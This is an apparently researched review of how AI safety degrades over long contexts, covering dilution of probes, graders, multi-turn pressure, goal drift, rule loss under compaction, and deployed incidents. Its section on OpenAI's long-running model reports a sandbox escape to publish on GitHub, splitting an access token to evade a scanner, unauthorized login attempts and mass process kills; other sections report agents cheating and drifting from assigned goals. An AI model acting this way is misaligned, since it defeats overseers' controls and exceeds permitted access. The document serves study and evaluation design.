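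The simplest case of dilution is a probe that averages its scores over every token in the prompt. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score +5 each and 900,000 harmless ones score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for a prompt with no attack, but the highest score is +5 however long the prompt is. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a probe that averages over stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of the long-context attacks, even though it was trained only on short prompts.

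Taking the highest score has the same problem as chunked checking, since a longer prompt has more places where a false alarm can occur. Another design missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

### Language models as graders of long transcripts

Researchers now often use a language model to grade the replies or transcripts in a safety test. If the grader misses more on long text, it can make a model appear safer as the input grows. Suppose 20% of a model's replies are unsafe at every length, and the grader's recall falls from 76% to 25%, as the average did in LongGuard. Ignoring false alarms, the measured share of unsafe replies would fall from 15% to 5%.

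Graders don't always become less accurate as outputs get longer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) compared four strong models as judges of long answers and reports. Accuracy generally fell with output length on three of its six datasets. On a fourth it was highest for outputs of moderate length, and on the others the judges did better on longer outputs.

In *ObjexMT* (2025), graders had to infer an attacker's aim from a conversation transcript, and their accuracy rose from 33% for the shortest quarter of transcripts to 81% for the longest. A longer conversation gives a grader more evidence of that aim. But most of these transcripts were only a few thousand characters long, so the result applies to the change from very short to short text, not to transcripts of 100,000 tokens. Because the effect of length depends on the task, evaluators have to measure it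 for their own grader and material.

Some of a grader's errors come from its instructions. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked language models to spot sessions in which an assistant had revealed another customer's data. In the easiest cases, the assistant gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type in place of an address. The models averaged 58.9% on these cases, and guessing would give 50%. When the prompt told them to check whether the value was the right kind of information, they reached 83.8%. An evaluator who sees a grader fail on long transcripts should therefore try more specific instructions before concluding that length is the cause.

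A grader can also have high accuracy and still miss most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that language-model judges caught only about one in five defects in real transcripts of agents that carry out transactions. If 5% of transcripts contain a defect, a grader that catches a fifth of them and never raises a false alarm is still right 96% of the time. Agreement with human graders can be high for the same reason.

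One remedy is to shorten the text the grader reads. Hadeliya and colleagues left out the padding, so its length couldn't affect the grading directly. They still had to replace the grader for GPT-5's responses, because a small model failed to recognise refusals in which GPT-5 offered a harmless alternative.

Lu and colleagues had one model summarise the document, a second list the risks in the instruction and a third give the verdict. On 500 human-checked cases, this arrangement was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 89.6% without the summary and 86.0% for a single GPT-4o mini. Padding is easy to remove when the researcher has added it, but in a real transcript nobody knows beforehand which parts are irrelevant, and a summary may leave out the one sentence that made a reply unsafe.

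## Simulated long conversations and agent runs

Researchers supplied every token of the long input in the padding tests, but in a conversation the model writes much of the input itself. Each reply depends on the standing instructions, the latest message and the whole dialogue so far. If the model gives half of a dangerous answer in its tenth reply, that half is still in the context at the fiftieth. The context also contains every position the model has taken and every attempt by the user to change its position. An agent's history grows in the same way, with tool calls and their results in place of most of the user's messages.

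A long conversation can therefore go wrong in ways that a long document can't. It also gives the model more opportunities to fail, even if its replies don't become less reliable.

### More chances to fail, or a higher failure rate

Suppose an agent breaks a rule with probability $p$ at each step, independently of all other steps. As with false alarms in chunked checking, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ steps is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p$ = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, this comes to 63%. The agent is no more likely to break the rule at step 1,000 than at step 1, but it has had 1,000 chances to do so. We can call this an effect of exposure. With degradation, by contrast, the per-step failure rate rises as the context grows.

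The share of runs with a failure doesn't show whether the failure rate is constant or climbs during a run. If the rate climbs steadily from zero to 0.2% over the 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one failure is again 63%. The two cases need different remedies, because splitting the work into ten runs of 100 steps, each with an empty context, reduces that chance to about 10% if the rate climbs as in the example but leaves it at 63% if the rate is constant.

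To detect degradation, researchers have to give a model the same test at several lengths and compare the failure rates. The formula also assumes that violations are independent. If one violation makes the next more likely, violations cluster in fewer runs, and the chance that a run contains at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate.

### A user who keeps asking

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open models by having each talk to a second copy of itself that had instructions to pursue one harmful request throughout the conversation. The request was either for medical advice that should come from a professional or for information about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

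Salmani and Lewis count depth in messages, starting from zero with the opening request, so depth 101 is the assistant's 51st reply. Up to depth 11, they generated two alternatives for every message and examined all the resulting branches, using ten random seeds. For greater depths, they followed 2,500 single conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of safe replies.

| Model | Request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
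|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

These rates are measured separately at each depth, so a constant chance of an unsafe reply would have kept them level. However, they don't prove that the models became more likely to give in as the conversation went on. If a model that has given in once keeps giving unsafe replies, the share of safe replies will fall steadily even when the chance of giving in is constant. Under that assumption, for GPT-OSS-20B and the medical request, about 13% of the conversations that were still safe would have turned unsafe with each reply up to depth 11, but only about 1% with each reply after that. Most of the risk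 would then have come early, and a conversation that had stayed safe for a while would have been fairly likely to remain so.

Real models can also return to refusing, so the truth may lie somewhere in between. Averages over all conversations can't show where, so a researcher would have to check whether a conversation that has been safe for 30 replies is more likely to fail at the next reply than one that has been safe for five.

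The simulated user's messages grew milder while the assistant's replies got worse. After depth 30 to 40, the classifier rated about half or more of the user's messages safe, so increasingly blatant requests can't explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis point out that a harmless-looking message such as "please continue" can still serve the same aim.

One classifier produced all the labels, and no human checked them. *LongGuard* found that such classifiers miss more unsafe text in longer inputs, which would make late replies look safer than they are. But a classifier may also be more likely to label an ambiguous reply unsafe when dozens of hostile messages precede it. Each model played both the assistant and the user, so each assistant faced a different user, and the long context may have affected the user as well.

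The study also has no neutral conversation of equal length that ends with the same harmful request, so we can't tell how much of the decline comes from length and how much from persistent pressure. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge this and describe their result as proof of concept. We also can't tell from two requests and three fairly small models how common the problem is in leading systems.

### Personas over 100 rounds

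Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, used a design that can detect degradation. They told seven models to play fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 or the vampire Lestat, and generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds. They cut each dialogue at ten points, from zero rounds to the full length, and asked the same test questions at each point. They asked each question in a fresh copy of the dialogue, so no question could influence the answer to another. They also ran the same procedure on the models without a persona.

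The models gradually stopped acting like their characters, although even the longest dialogues (60,000 to 110,000 tokens, depending on the model) fitted within their context windows. The models' style, knowledge and answers to personality questions moved towards those of the same model without a persona. By the last round, 41% fewer word patterns distinguished the two. Larger models lost less of the persona, but still a measurable amount.

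The persona faded faster when the user asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they interviewed the character. This difference remained after the researchers accounted for token count, so the content of the conversation mattered as well as its length.

Models with a persona refused more harmful requests as the dialogue went on, the opposite of the trend in Salmani and Lewis's study. At the start, they complied with more of these requests than models without a persona, but the gap narrowed over the dialogue. Google's Gemma 3, playing Lestat, answered in character when asked at the start how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds. In the interview dialogues, models also refused harmless requests more often, such as one about how to stage a massacre for a television show.

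An instruction that loses its influence can make a model safer or less safe, depending on its content. Here, the persona had weakened the refusals that the models learned in training, and those refusals returned as the persona faded. If the opening instruction had been a safety rule, the same fading would have made the models less safe. But a return to default behaviour can't explain Salmani and Lewis's result, because the models in their study moved away from their trained refusals. The most obvious difference is that Salmani and Lewis's simulated user kept pressing for the harmful answer, while the persona dialogues were innocuous.

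General instruction-following also changed during the dialogues about practical tasks, improving at first and then declining. This happened both with and without a persona, so role-play can't have caused the later decline. On a second test, which checks precise requirements such as using four different conjunctions, most changes were small enough to be due to chance. A language model graded most of the replies, and its ratings agreed substantially but not perfectly with one researcher's.

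### Changing positions after debate and reading

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after the models had debated a topic or read about it. The researchers define a model's "belief" as the side it takes when asked, or the side implied by an action it chooses. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary conversation, because the researchers chose topics on which models often disagree, including safety questions that one model answered and another refused.

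Reading had smaller effects. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to political questions after reading up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure. The changes generally went in the political direction of the text, which random variation between two answers wouldn't explain. The experiment changed only the model's context, not its parameters, so a new conversation would start from the original answers. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026), a summary of this work, inaccurately describes Grok 4 as "trained on" the texts.

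When one model tried to persuade another, the second model's stated positions changed in the first few rounds and then levelled off, but its choice of actions kept changing up to the tenth round. An evaluator who only asked the model for its opinion would have missed the later change. When models read conservative texts, they generally changed more as the amount they read increased from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens, whereas with progressive texts a change usually came early or not at all.

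To find out what caused the shifts, Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most closely related to each question. Grok 4 had changed its answer in 90% of cases after reading a selection of conservative texts, and with those sentences hidden it still did so in 83% to 90%. They conclude that the broader framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic. But when they gave Grok 4 only the 50 most relevant sentences from the same texts, it again changed 90% of its answers. A short extract could therefore have as much effect as the whole text, so length is an unlikely cause of these particular shifts.

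A changed answer is a safety problem when a model gives up a position its developers meant it to keep, such as declining a harmful request. Other changes can be reasonable, for example when the model is responding to a good argument.

### Keeping to a goal

Agents can drift away from a goal as well as from a position. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, set a goal such as maximising profit. The agents then received emails and news items that promoted a conflicting goal, such as lowering carbon emissions, but contained no instruction to switch goals.

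On a scale where 1 means complete drift, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the prompt simply stated the profit goal. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift substantially. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The score compares the agent's total investments over the whole period with those in a run without pressure. An early lapse therefore still counts if the agent later recovers, and the score can't show whether lapses become more frequent.

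Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models and a score for each step:

$$\text{drift}_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that fit the goal and $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that don't. An agent with 70% of its budget in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3, and it can return to zero by selling the wrong ones. All the newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B, stayed close to zero for 30 steps.

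These models then continued for ten steps from a 30-step history in which a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly drifted further. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

Both histories were 30 steps long, so the number of steps can't explain why the same models held their goal after one but not the other. The comparison is imperfect because a model that takes over from GPT-4o-mini also inherits a portfolio full of the wrong stocks. Some of the apparent drift came from an unclear prompt. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held. All the models also continued from the same GPT-4o-mini run. In a second simulation,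 set in an emergency room, the effect depended heavily on the setting.

### Fading attention, consistency and imitation

Attention dilution is one possible explanation for these failures, because it could weaken the effect of an instruction at the start of a conversation as the text grows. The return to default behaviour in the persona study is consistent with this. Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest dilution as a plausible cause, but they didn't measure attention.

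Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, also blames dilution, but some of the results suggest another cause. At the second turn of a simulated debugging session, the models read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At turns ranging from 5 to 25, the models received the same request for an incident report.

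With 20 long tool descriptions added to the context, Mistral Large 3 followed the instruction not to use bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number in every report. Both percentages are based on single replies to the same request, so the drop reflects a higher failure rate per reply, not just more chances to fail.

But both rules came from the same file, so dilution alone should have weakened both. Imitation could explain the difference. Every reply with an incident number gives the model another example to copy, while a reply without bullet points leaves no such visible example. After one lapse, though, the context contains bullet points for the model to copy.

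Gamage also replaced the tool descriptions with neutral text of similar length for two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Between 62% and 100% of the harm came from the descriptions' content, and the rest from the additional tokens. Gamage didn't run this test on Mistral Large 3, and Google's Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. We also don't know whether a ban on revealing passwords would lose its effect as a ban on bullet points does.

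Another explanation is consistency, a model's tendency to stand by what it has already said. This fits the continuing decline in Salmani and Lewis's experiment after the user's messages had become milder. Menon and colleagues tested it more directly by having models pursue profit for 15 steps and then replacing that goal in the system prompt with reducing emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently continued to pursue profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models. Fading attention doesn't explain the failures to switch well, since the new goal was in the same place as the old one had been when the models followed it.

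Imitation is a broader explanation, in which the model continues a pattern regardless of who produced it. Arike and colleagues found that drift accompanied a growing tendency to match patterns as the context got longer. The takeover experiment supports imitation more strongly, because the models continued drift they hadn't started. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits a similar tendency within a single long prompt. Induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier text, could be part of the mechanism, but none of these researchers examined the models' internals.

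Even the takeover experiment can't fully separate imitation from consistency. GPT-4o-mini's actions appeared in the history where the tested model's own actions would normally be, so the tested model may have treated them as its own. A cleaner test would show a model the same actions twice, once as its own and once labelled as another agent's.

### When a summary replaces the history

All three explanations apply only if the instruction is still in the context, which may not be the case in long agent runs. When the history approaches a set length, the software running the agent has a model summarise it, then replaces the history with the summary. This is called compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), Anthropic recommends compacting at about 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some work and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks, well before a large window is full.

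Systems that summarise earlier steps differ in what else they keep. *RECAP* (2026) has the model summarise progress, decisions, constraints and next steps, and keeps the original task prompt and the latest step word for word. Other systems replace the task prompt as well, so a rule in the prompt is lost unless the summary repeats it.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether models still follow a rule when a summary of their history omits it. Seven models received rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did some routine work, and then received a request that would break the rule. With the full history in view, no model broke a rule. After the history was compacted into a summary once, they broke rules in 30% of cases. In a check of 81 compacted runs, the models never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 40% of those it had dropped.

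Chen isolated the cause with GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model broke no rules when it had an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens, but broke them in 60% of runs when it had a summary that left the rule out. When Chen restored the rule to the same summary, the rate fell back to zero. The results also depended on which model wrote the summary, as GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 1 of 15 runs with its own summaries and in 8 of 15 with DeepSeek's.

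Violations of company-specific rules rose most, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for norms that models also learn in training, such as protecting customers' personal data. Models followed rules in the system prompt, which the software didn't compact, as well as before. However, Chen used very short summaries, and violations fell from 28% to 7% when the limit rose from 15 words to 300. The histories were also short, so the experiment tests the effect of deletion, not length.

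In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction in much longer runs with leading models. In one task, the agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. Although the software told the model to keep constraints, the first summary omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.9 and the thirtieth omitted 2.7. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7.

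The total number of lost rules grows because each compaction is another chance to lose one, and a lost rule can't be recovered. But the risk per summary doesn't seem to rise. If every summary had the same chance of losing a surviving rule as the first one did, about 2.9 of the three rules would be gone by the tenth, and the actual loss was smaller. The averages also mix models that compact at different rates and differ greatly in how much they lose.

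Salle and colleagues saw agents cheat, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction can't have started it. They suggest that cheating may even cause the loss, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to repeat it in a summary.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81% of the instructions. It lost 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out a program's purpose from its files, but it can't recover a request not to touch a certain folder unless someone wrote it down elsewhere.

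This difference may explain why compaction can look harmless in ability tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each did about as well when compaction began at 160,000 tokens as when it began at 380,000. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), which compacts the histories of runs that had succeeded, reports larger losses. The best model tested, Claude Opus 5, completed only 68.5% of the tasks from the summary. Some of those runs might have failed on a second attempt even with the full history.

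Summaries can also mislead by what they include. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent may not be able to tell a plan in a summary from an established fact. Writing the summary is itself a long-context task, and *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) notes that summaries of 96,000-token histories tend to be short and inconsistent.

Chen's remedy was to copy the rules back into the context after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero in the main tests. For this to work, the software must identify which sentences are rules, which is easy for a company policy but harder for a request a user makes in passing two hours into a session.

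## Evidence from deployed systems

In deployed systems, users choose the topic, aims and length of a conversation, which researchers set themselves in simulations. Some users keep a conversation going far longer than any tester would. Microsoft and OpenAI have both reported that their products became less reliable as a conversation or task went on. Such reports can reveal failures that testing missed, but they omit most of the information needed to explain those failures or estimate how common they are.

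### Microsoft's limit on Bing chats

In February 2023, Microsoft limited chats with the new chatbot in its Bing search engine to five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn was one question from the user and one reply. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* (2023) that very long sessions "can confuse the underlying chat model". After five turns, the user had to start a new topic with an empty context.

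Only about 1% of Bing conversations had 50 or more messages. A few days later, Microsoft wrote in a follow-up post that a handful of cases had prompted the limit on chat length, and that its internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions. Evidence from real use is strongest for such rare cases. If a chatbot fails badly in one conversation out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching the failure, but a product with 10 million conversations a day will produce about 100 cases daily.

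The session limit guards against degradation by keeping the context short, while the daily limit only reduces exposure. Microsoft introduced both at once, so even a clear fall in complaints wouldn't have shown which one had worked.

By 8 March, Microsoft had raised the limits to 10 turns per session and 120 per day (Digital Trends, 2023). A Microsoft executive cited steady progress with quality but gave no failure rates. The model may have become more reliable in long sessions, or the company may have accepted more risk because users wanted longer chats.

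### OpenAI's statement on long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress and where its safeguards had fallen short. OpenAI says these safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

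OpenAI's statement is good evidence that such failures happened, because a company has little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. In OpenAI's example, the model handles the subject properly early on and badly later, so the company is describing behaviour that gets worse during a conversation, not just the extra chances to fail in a longer one. But OpenAI doesn't say in the statement how many messages this took, how often it happened or how the company found out.

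The word "degrade" could also mislead. A conversation changes the model's context but not its parameters, so whatever the model learned in training is still there at the last message. The explanations suggested by simulated conversations (fading attention to early text, consistency with earlier replies, imitation of a pattern) could all apply here, and OpenAI doesn't choose between them.

Another problem with comparing long and short conversations from real users is that different people have them. Suppose that 1% of short conversations and 10% of long ones involve a person in crisis, and that the chatbot gives an unsafe reply in 2% of those conversations, whatever their length, and in no others. Unsafe replies will then occur in 0.02% of short conversations and 0.2% of long ones, a tenfold difference, even though length has no effect on the model. A developer could avoid this error by comparing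 early and late replies to similar messages from similar users, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did so.

The same statement lists a separate weakness in the classifiers that block harmful content, which underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI was also researching how to keep safeguards working across several conversations, so that ChatGPT would still respond appropriately if someone mentioned suicide in one chat and then opened another. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced updates for cases in which signs of risk emerge gradually. This problem is only partly about length, because a model that judges each message on its own can miss such signs even in a fairly short conversation.

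The Decoder reports that OpenAI has since claimed an improvement, with an updated GPT-5 over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations. This could mean that 95% of conversations contained no unsafe reply, or that 95% of individual replies were safe. In the second case, if errors were independent, a conversation with 50 replies would have a 92% chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. The test cases were challenging by design, so the failure rate in everyday use is probably lower.

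Such a figure is useful only if the developer reports the number of turns and tokens and the failures at each length. These details belong in the system card, a document about a new model's abilities and safety tests that developers publish at its release. Google DeepMind's researchers published lengths and error rates for their detectors of cyberattack requests, but those results are for long collections of code, so we can infer little from them about how a chatbot treats a distressed user after 300 messages.

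### Lawsuits over prolonged use

On the day OpenAI published its 2025 statement, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued the company. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises the complaint, which alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, came to depend on it and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025. The complaint also alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicide and gave him instructions.

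OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company says Adam broke its terms of use, that he had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts going back to the age of 11, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. The logs OpenAI submitted to the court are sealed.

Even if every allegation is true, months of use are different from a long context, because a user who talks to a chatbot every day may open hundreds of separate conversations, each starting with a nearly empty context. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory, a feature that carries information from one conversation to another, had recorded Adam's age and his description of the chatbot as his "primary lifeline". A few stored sentences like these can influence a conversation of only three messages.

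The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged two or three messages a week for self-harm content in December 2024 and more than 20 a week by April 2025. Part of this increase may reflect more time spent chatting, and we'd need to know what share of all messages were flagged to tell. The systems allegedly flagged 377 messages in total, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. If these numbers are right, OpenAI's software detected at least some of the danger at the time. For those messages, the failure was in what the system did after flagging them. Classifiers overlooking an unsafe passage in a long text, as in tests like *LongGuard*, can't explain that failure.

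Many more lawsuits followed, and a California court coordinated twelve of them as the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases after a hearing in January 2026. Five of the eight cases in the original motion involve deaths (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50.

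In October, plaintiffs filed 13 more complaints against OpenAI in two days, eight of them from state attorneys general (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Two private plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT manipulated them over several months until they developed psychosis (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). A third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. It alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that presented death as freedom.

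The coordinated cases were still under way on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families' efforts to hold OpenAI responsible. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put their number at 33. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, because OpenAI argues that strict rules on defective products don't apply to services.

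Courts in related cases have decided little about causation. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a state case about the same deaths, ruling only that the two cases differed enough to continue separately (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). An earlier suit against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, was settled before the court reached the merits (Mondaq, *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*).

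The number of lawsuits doesn't measure how often long conversations go wrong. People sue when they suffer serious harm, learn that they have a claim and find a lawyer, and the lawsuits leave out long conversations that went well. The complaints also cover very different matters. Those from the attorneys general include dangerous medical advice, the collection of children's data and agents that commit computer crimes.

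Court cases could eventually produce better evidence if experts get access to complete chat logs. The logs would show how long each conversation was and what the model had in its context when it gave a harmful reply. Experts could also cut a conversation at several points and give the model the same message each time, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues did with their fictional characters. They would need the original model version, which the company may no longer run, and its settings. The test would cover only the chatbot's replies, since no experiment can show how the person would have responded to a different answer.

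### The long-running model that OpenAI paused

Agents can work for hours or days without any message from a user. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the company's internal use of such a model, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The model did things that OpenAI's existing safety tests had not picked up, and the company paused its use.

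In one incident, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It had been instructed to post the results only to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on the public site GitHub. Its sandbox, a restricted environment, was meant to block outside access, so the model spent an hour looking for a vulnerability, found one and uploaded its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later records cite it.

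In the other incident, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program was running, so the scanner never received the whole string.

In the first incident, the model may have failed to attend to the instruction to use only Slack, which could have been far back in the context by the time it had results to post. But the model had also received a conflicting instruction, and it might have made the same choice in a short run. OpenAI doesn't report testing whether it would.

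Fading attention is a poor explanation for the second incident. The model was still aware of the scanner, since it wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was taking these steps to get around it.

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to persistence. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a barrier, while this one often kept trying. The extra attempts themselves raise the risk, because a model that tries a hundred times to escape a sandbox is far more likely to succeed than one that gives up after five, even if both recall every instruction perfectly.

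Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI reports that its models were "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs, and that a model trained to remember instructions stayed aligned for longer. This fits the loss of rules in simulated runs, but OpenAI gives no lengths or failure rates and doesn't mention attention. It also doesn't say whether the software summarised the history during these runs. If it did, some instructions may have disappeared from the context altogether. The success of the extra training doesn't reveal the cause either, because a model could learn to attend more strongly to old instructions, repeat them in its notes or preserve them in summaries.

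Before it restored limited access, OpenAI also turned the observed failures into new tests, gave users a better view of what the model was doing in long sessions, and added a monitor that can pause a session. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions, since each step may look acceptable when the sequence as a whole does not. Because it has to process a long record, the monitor needs testing on long inputs as much as the agent does.

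To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones that were missed to be low severity. In one of these, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on a machine, and the command had no effect only because it timed out. In another, the model tried without good reason to log in to other employees' machines, and failed. OpenAI seems to have based its severity ratings partly on the outcome, and the same commands could have done more damage in other circumstances. The reruns were also inexact, because OpenAI couldn't fully reconstruct the original environments and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour.

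OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of sessions, which the post doesn't give. If $n$ independent sessions pass without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. That is one failure in 100 sessions if $n$ is 300, and one in 10,000 if $n$ is 30,000.

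Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general's complaints also cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The states use the incident to argue that agents can act against the user's intention, which doesn't depend on how long the agents' context was.

OpenAI's account of its long-running model shows that long agent runs carry risks, but it doesn't identify attention as the cause. To test that explanation, an investigator would have to check whether the same agents obeyed a restriction when it was recent but broke it when it was far back in the context, with the task and obstacles unchanged.

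## How to design and read a long-context safety test

A controlled test can show whether a long context makes a system less safe, which incident reports do not settle. The test needs comparisons that separate the effect of length from other causes, such as a persistent user or a loss of ability, and enough runs to detect a modest change. Long inputs are expensive, so testers have to choose these comparisons carefully.

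### A claim that the test could disprove

The tester should first write down the claim to be tested. Suppose a company runs a customer-service assistant that reads the full history of each case. The claim might be that, with up to 200,000 tokens of history, the assistant refuses at least 95% of requests for another customer's data and completes at least 90% of comparable legitimate requests. This sets a maximum length and a pass mark for each behaviour. An assistant that refused everything would fail because it would complete no legitimate requests.

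The maximum test length should reflect the longest sessions in real use, because the rare long sessions can be the risky ones, as with Bing's chats. An outside tester without usage data can use the longest input the product accepts.

NAAIMES is a network through which nine countries and the European Union cooperate on AI testing. Its guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), asks evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests. The guide's glossary describes as best practice preregistration, in which testers fix their aims and methods before collecting data. A test with many lengths and positions produces dozens of results, and a tester without a plan made in advance could easily report only the convenient ones.

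### Lengths, positions and filler

A practical grid of lengths is 1,000, 10,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The company in the example could stop at 200,000, but a general chatbot that accepts a million tokens needs testing over the whole range. If the results change abruptly between two lengths, the tester can add lengths in between. Hadeliya and colleagues found such a drop in Grok 4 Fast's scores between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. On this grid, the drop would appear between 50,000 and 200,000, and extra runs at 100,000 would narrow it down.

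At each length, the relevant text should appear in several positions. In LongGuard, Chen and colleagues placed it at the start, at the end, and after 25%, 50% and 75% of the filler. To place a 100-word passage at the 25% point of a 10,000-word input, a program puts 2,475 words of filler before it and 7,425 after. In a conversation, the tester could move the rule, the harmful material or the final request. It's best to move one at a time and leave the others where they would be in real use.

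The test also needs at least two types of filler. One is neutral text of the kind the system normally reads, such as routine messages about deliveries and refunds. The other is text that competes with the relevant text, such as requests for personal data from customers who have proved their identity.

The longer filler should contain the shorter one, so that going from 50,000 to 200,000 tokens adds 150,000 tokens and changes nothing else. Otherwise, different results at the two lengths may come from differences in the text rather than the length.

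### Controls for ability, dilution and pressure

Each harmful task needs a harmless twin that requires the same tools, number of steps and amount of text. If the harmful task is to look up someone's address and send a threatening letter, the twin could be to look up the address and send an invitation. If the model's scores on both tasks fall, it has probably lost ability.

Testers are sometimes tempted to save money by running fewer of the harmless twin tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped running GPT-5 on harmless tasks beyond 10,000 tokens of padding because the early results were stable and the runs were expensive. We therefore don't know how well GPT-5 could do harmless tasks at the lengths where it still refused most harmful ones.

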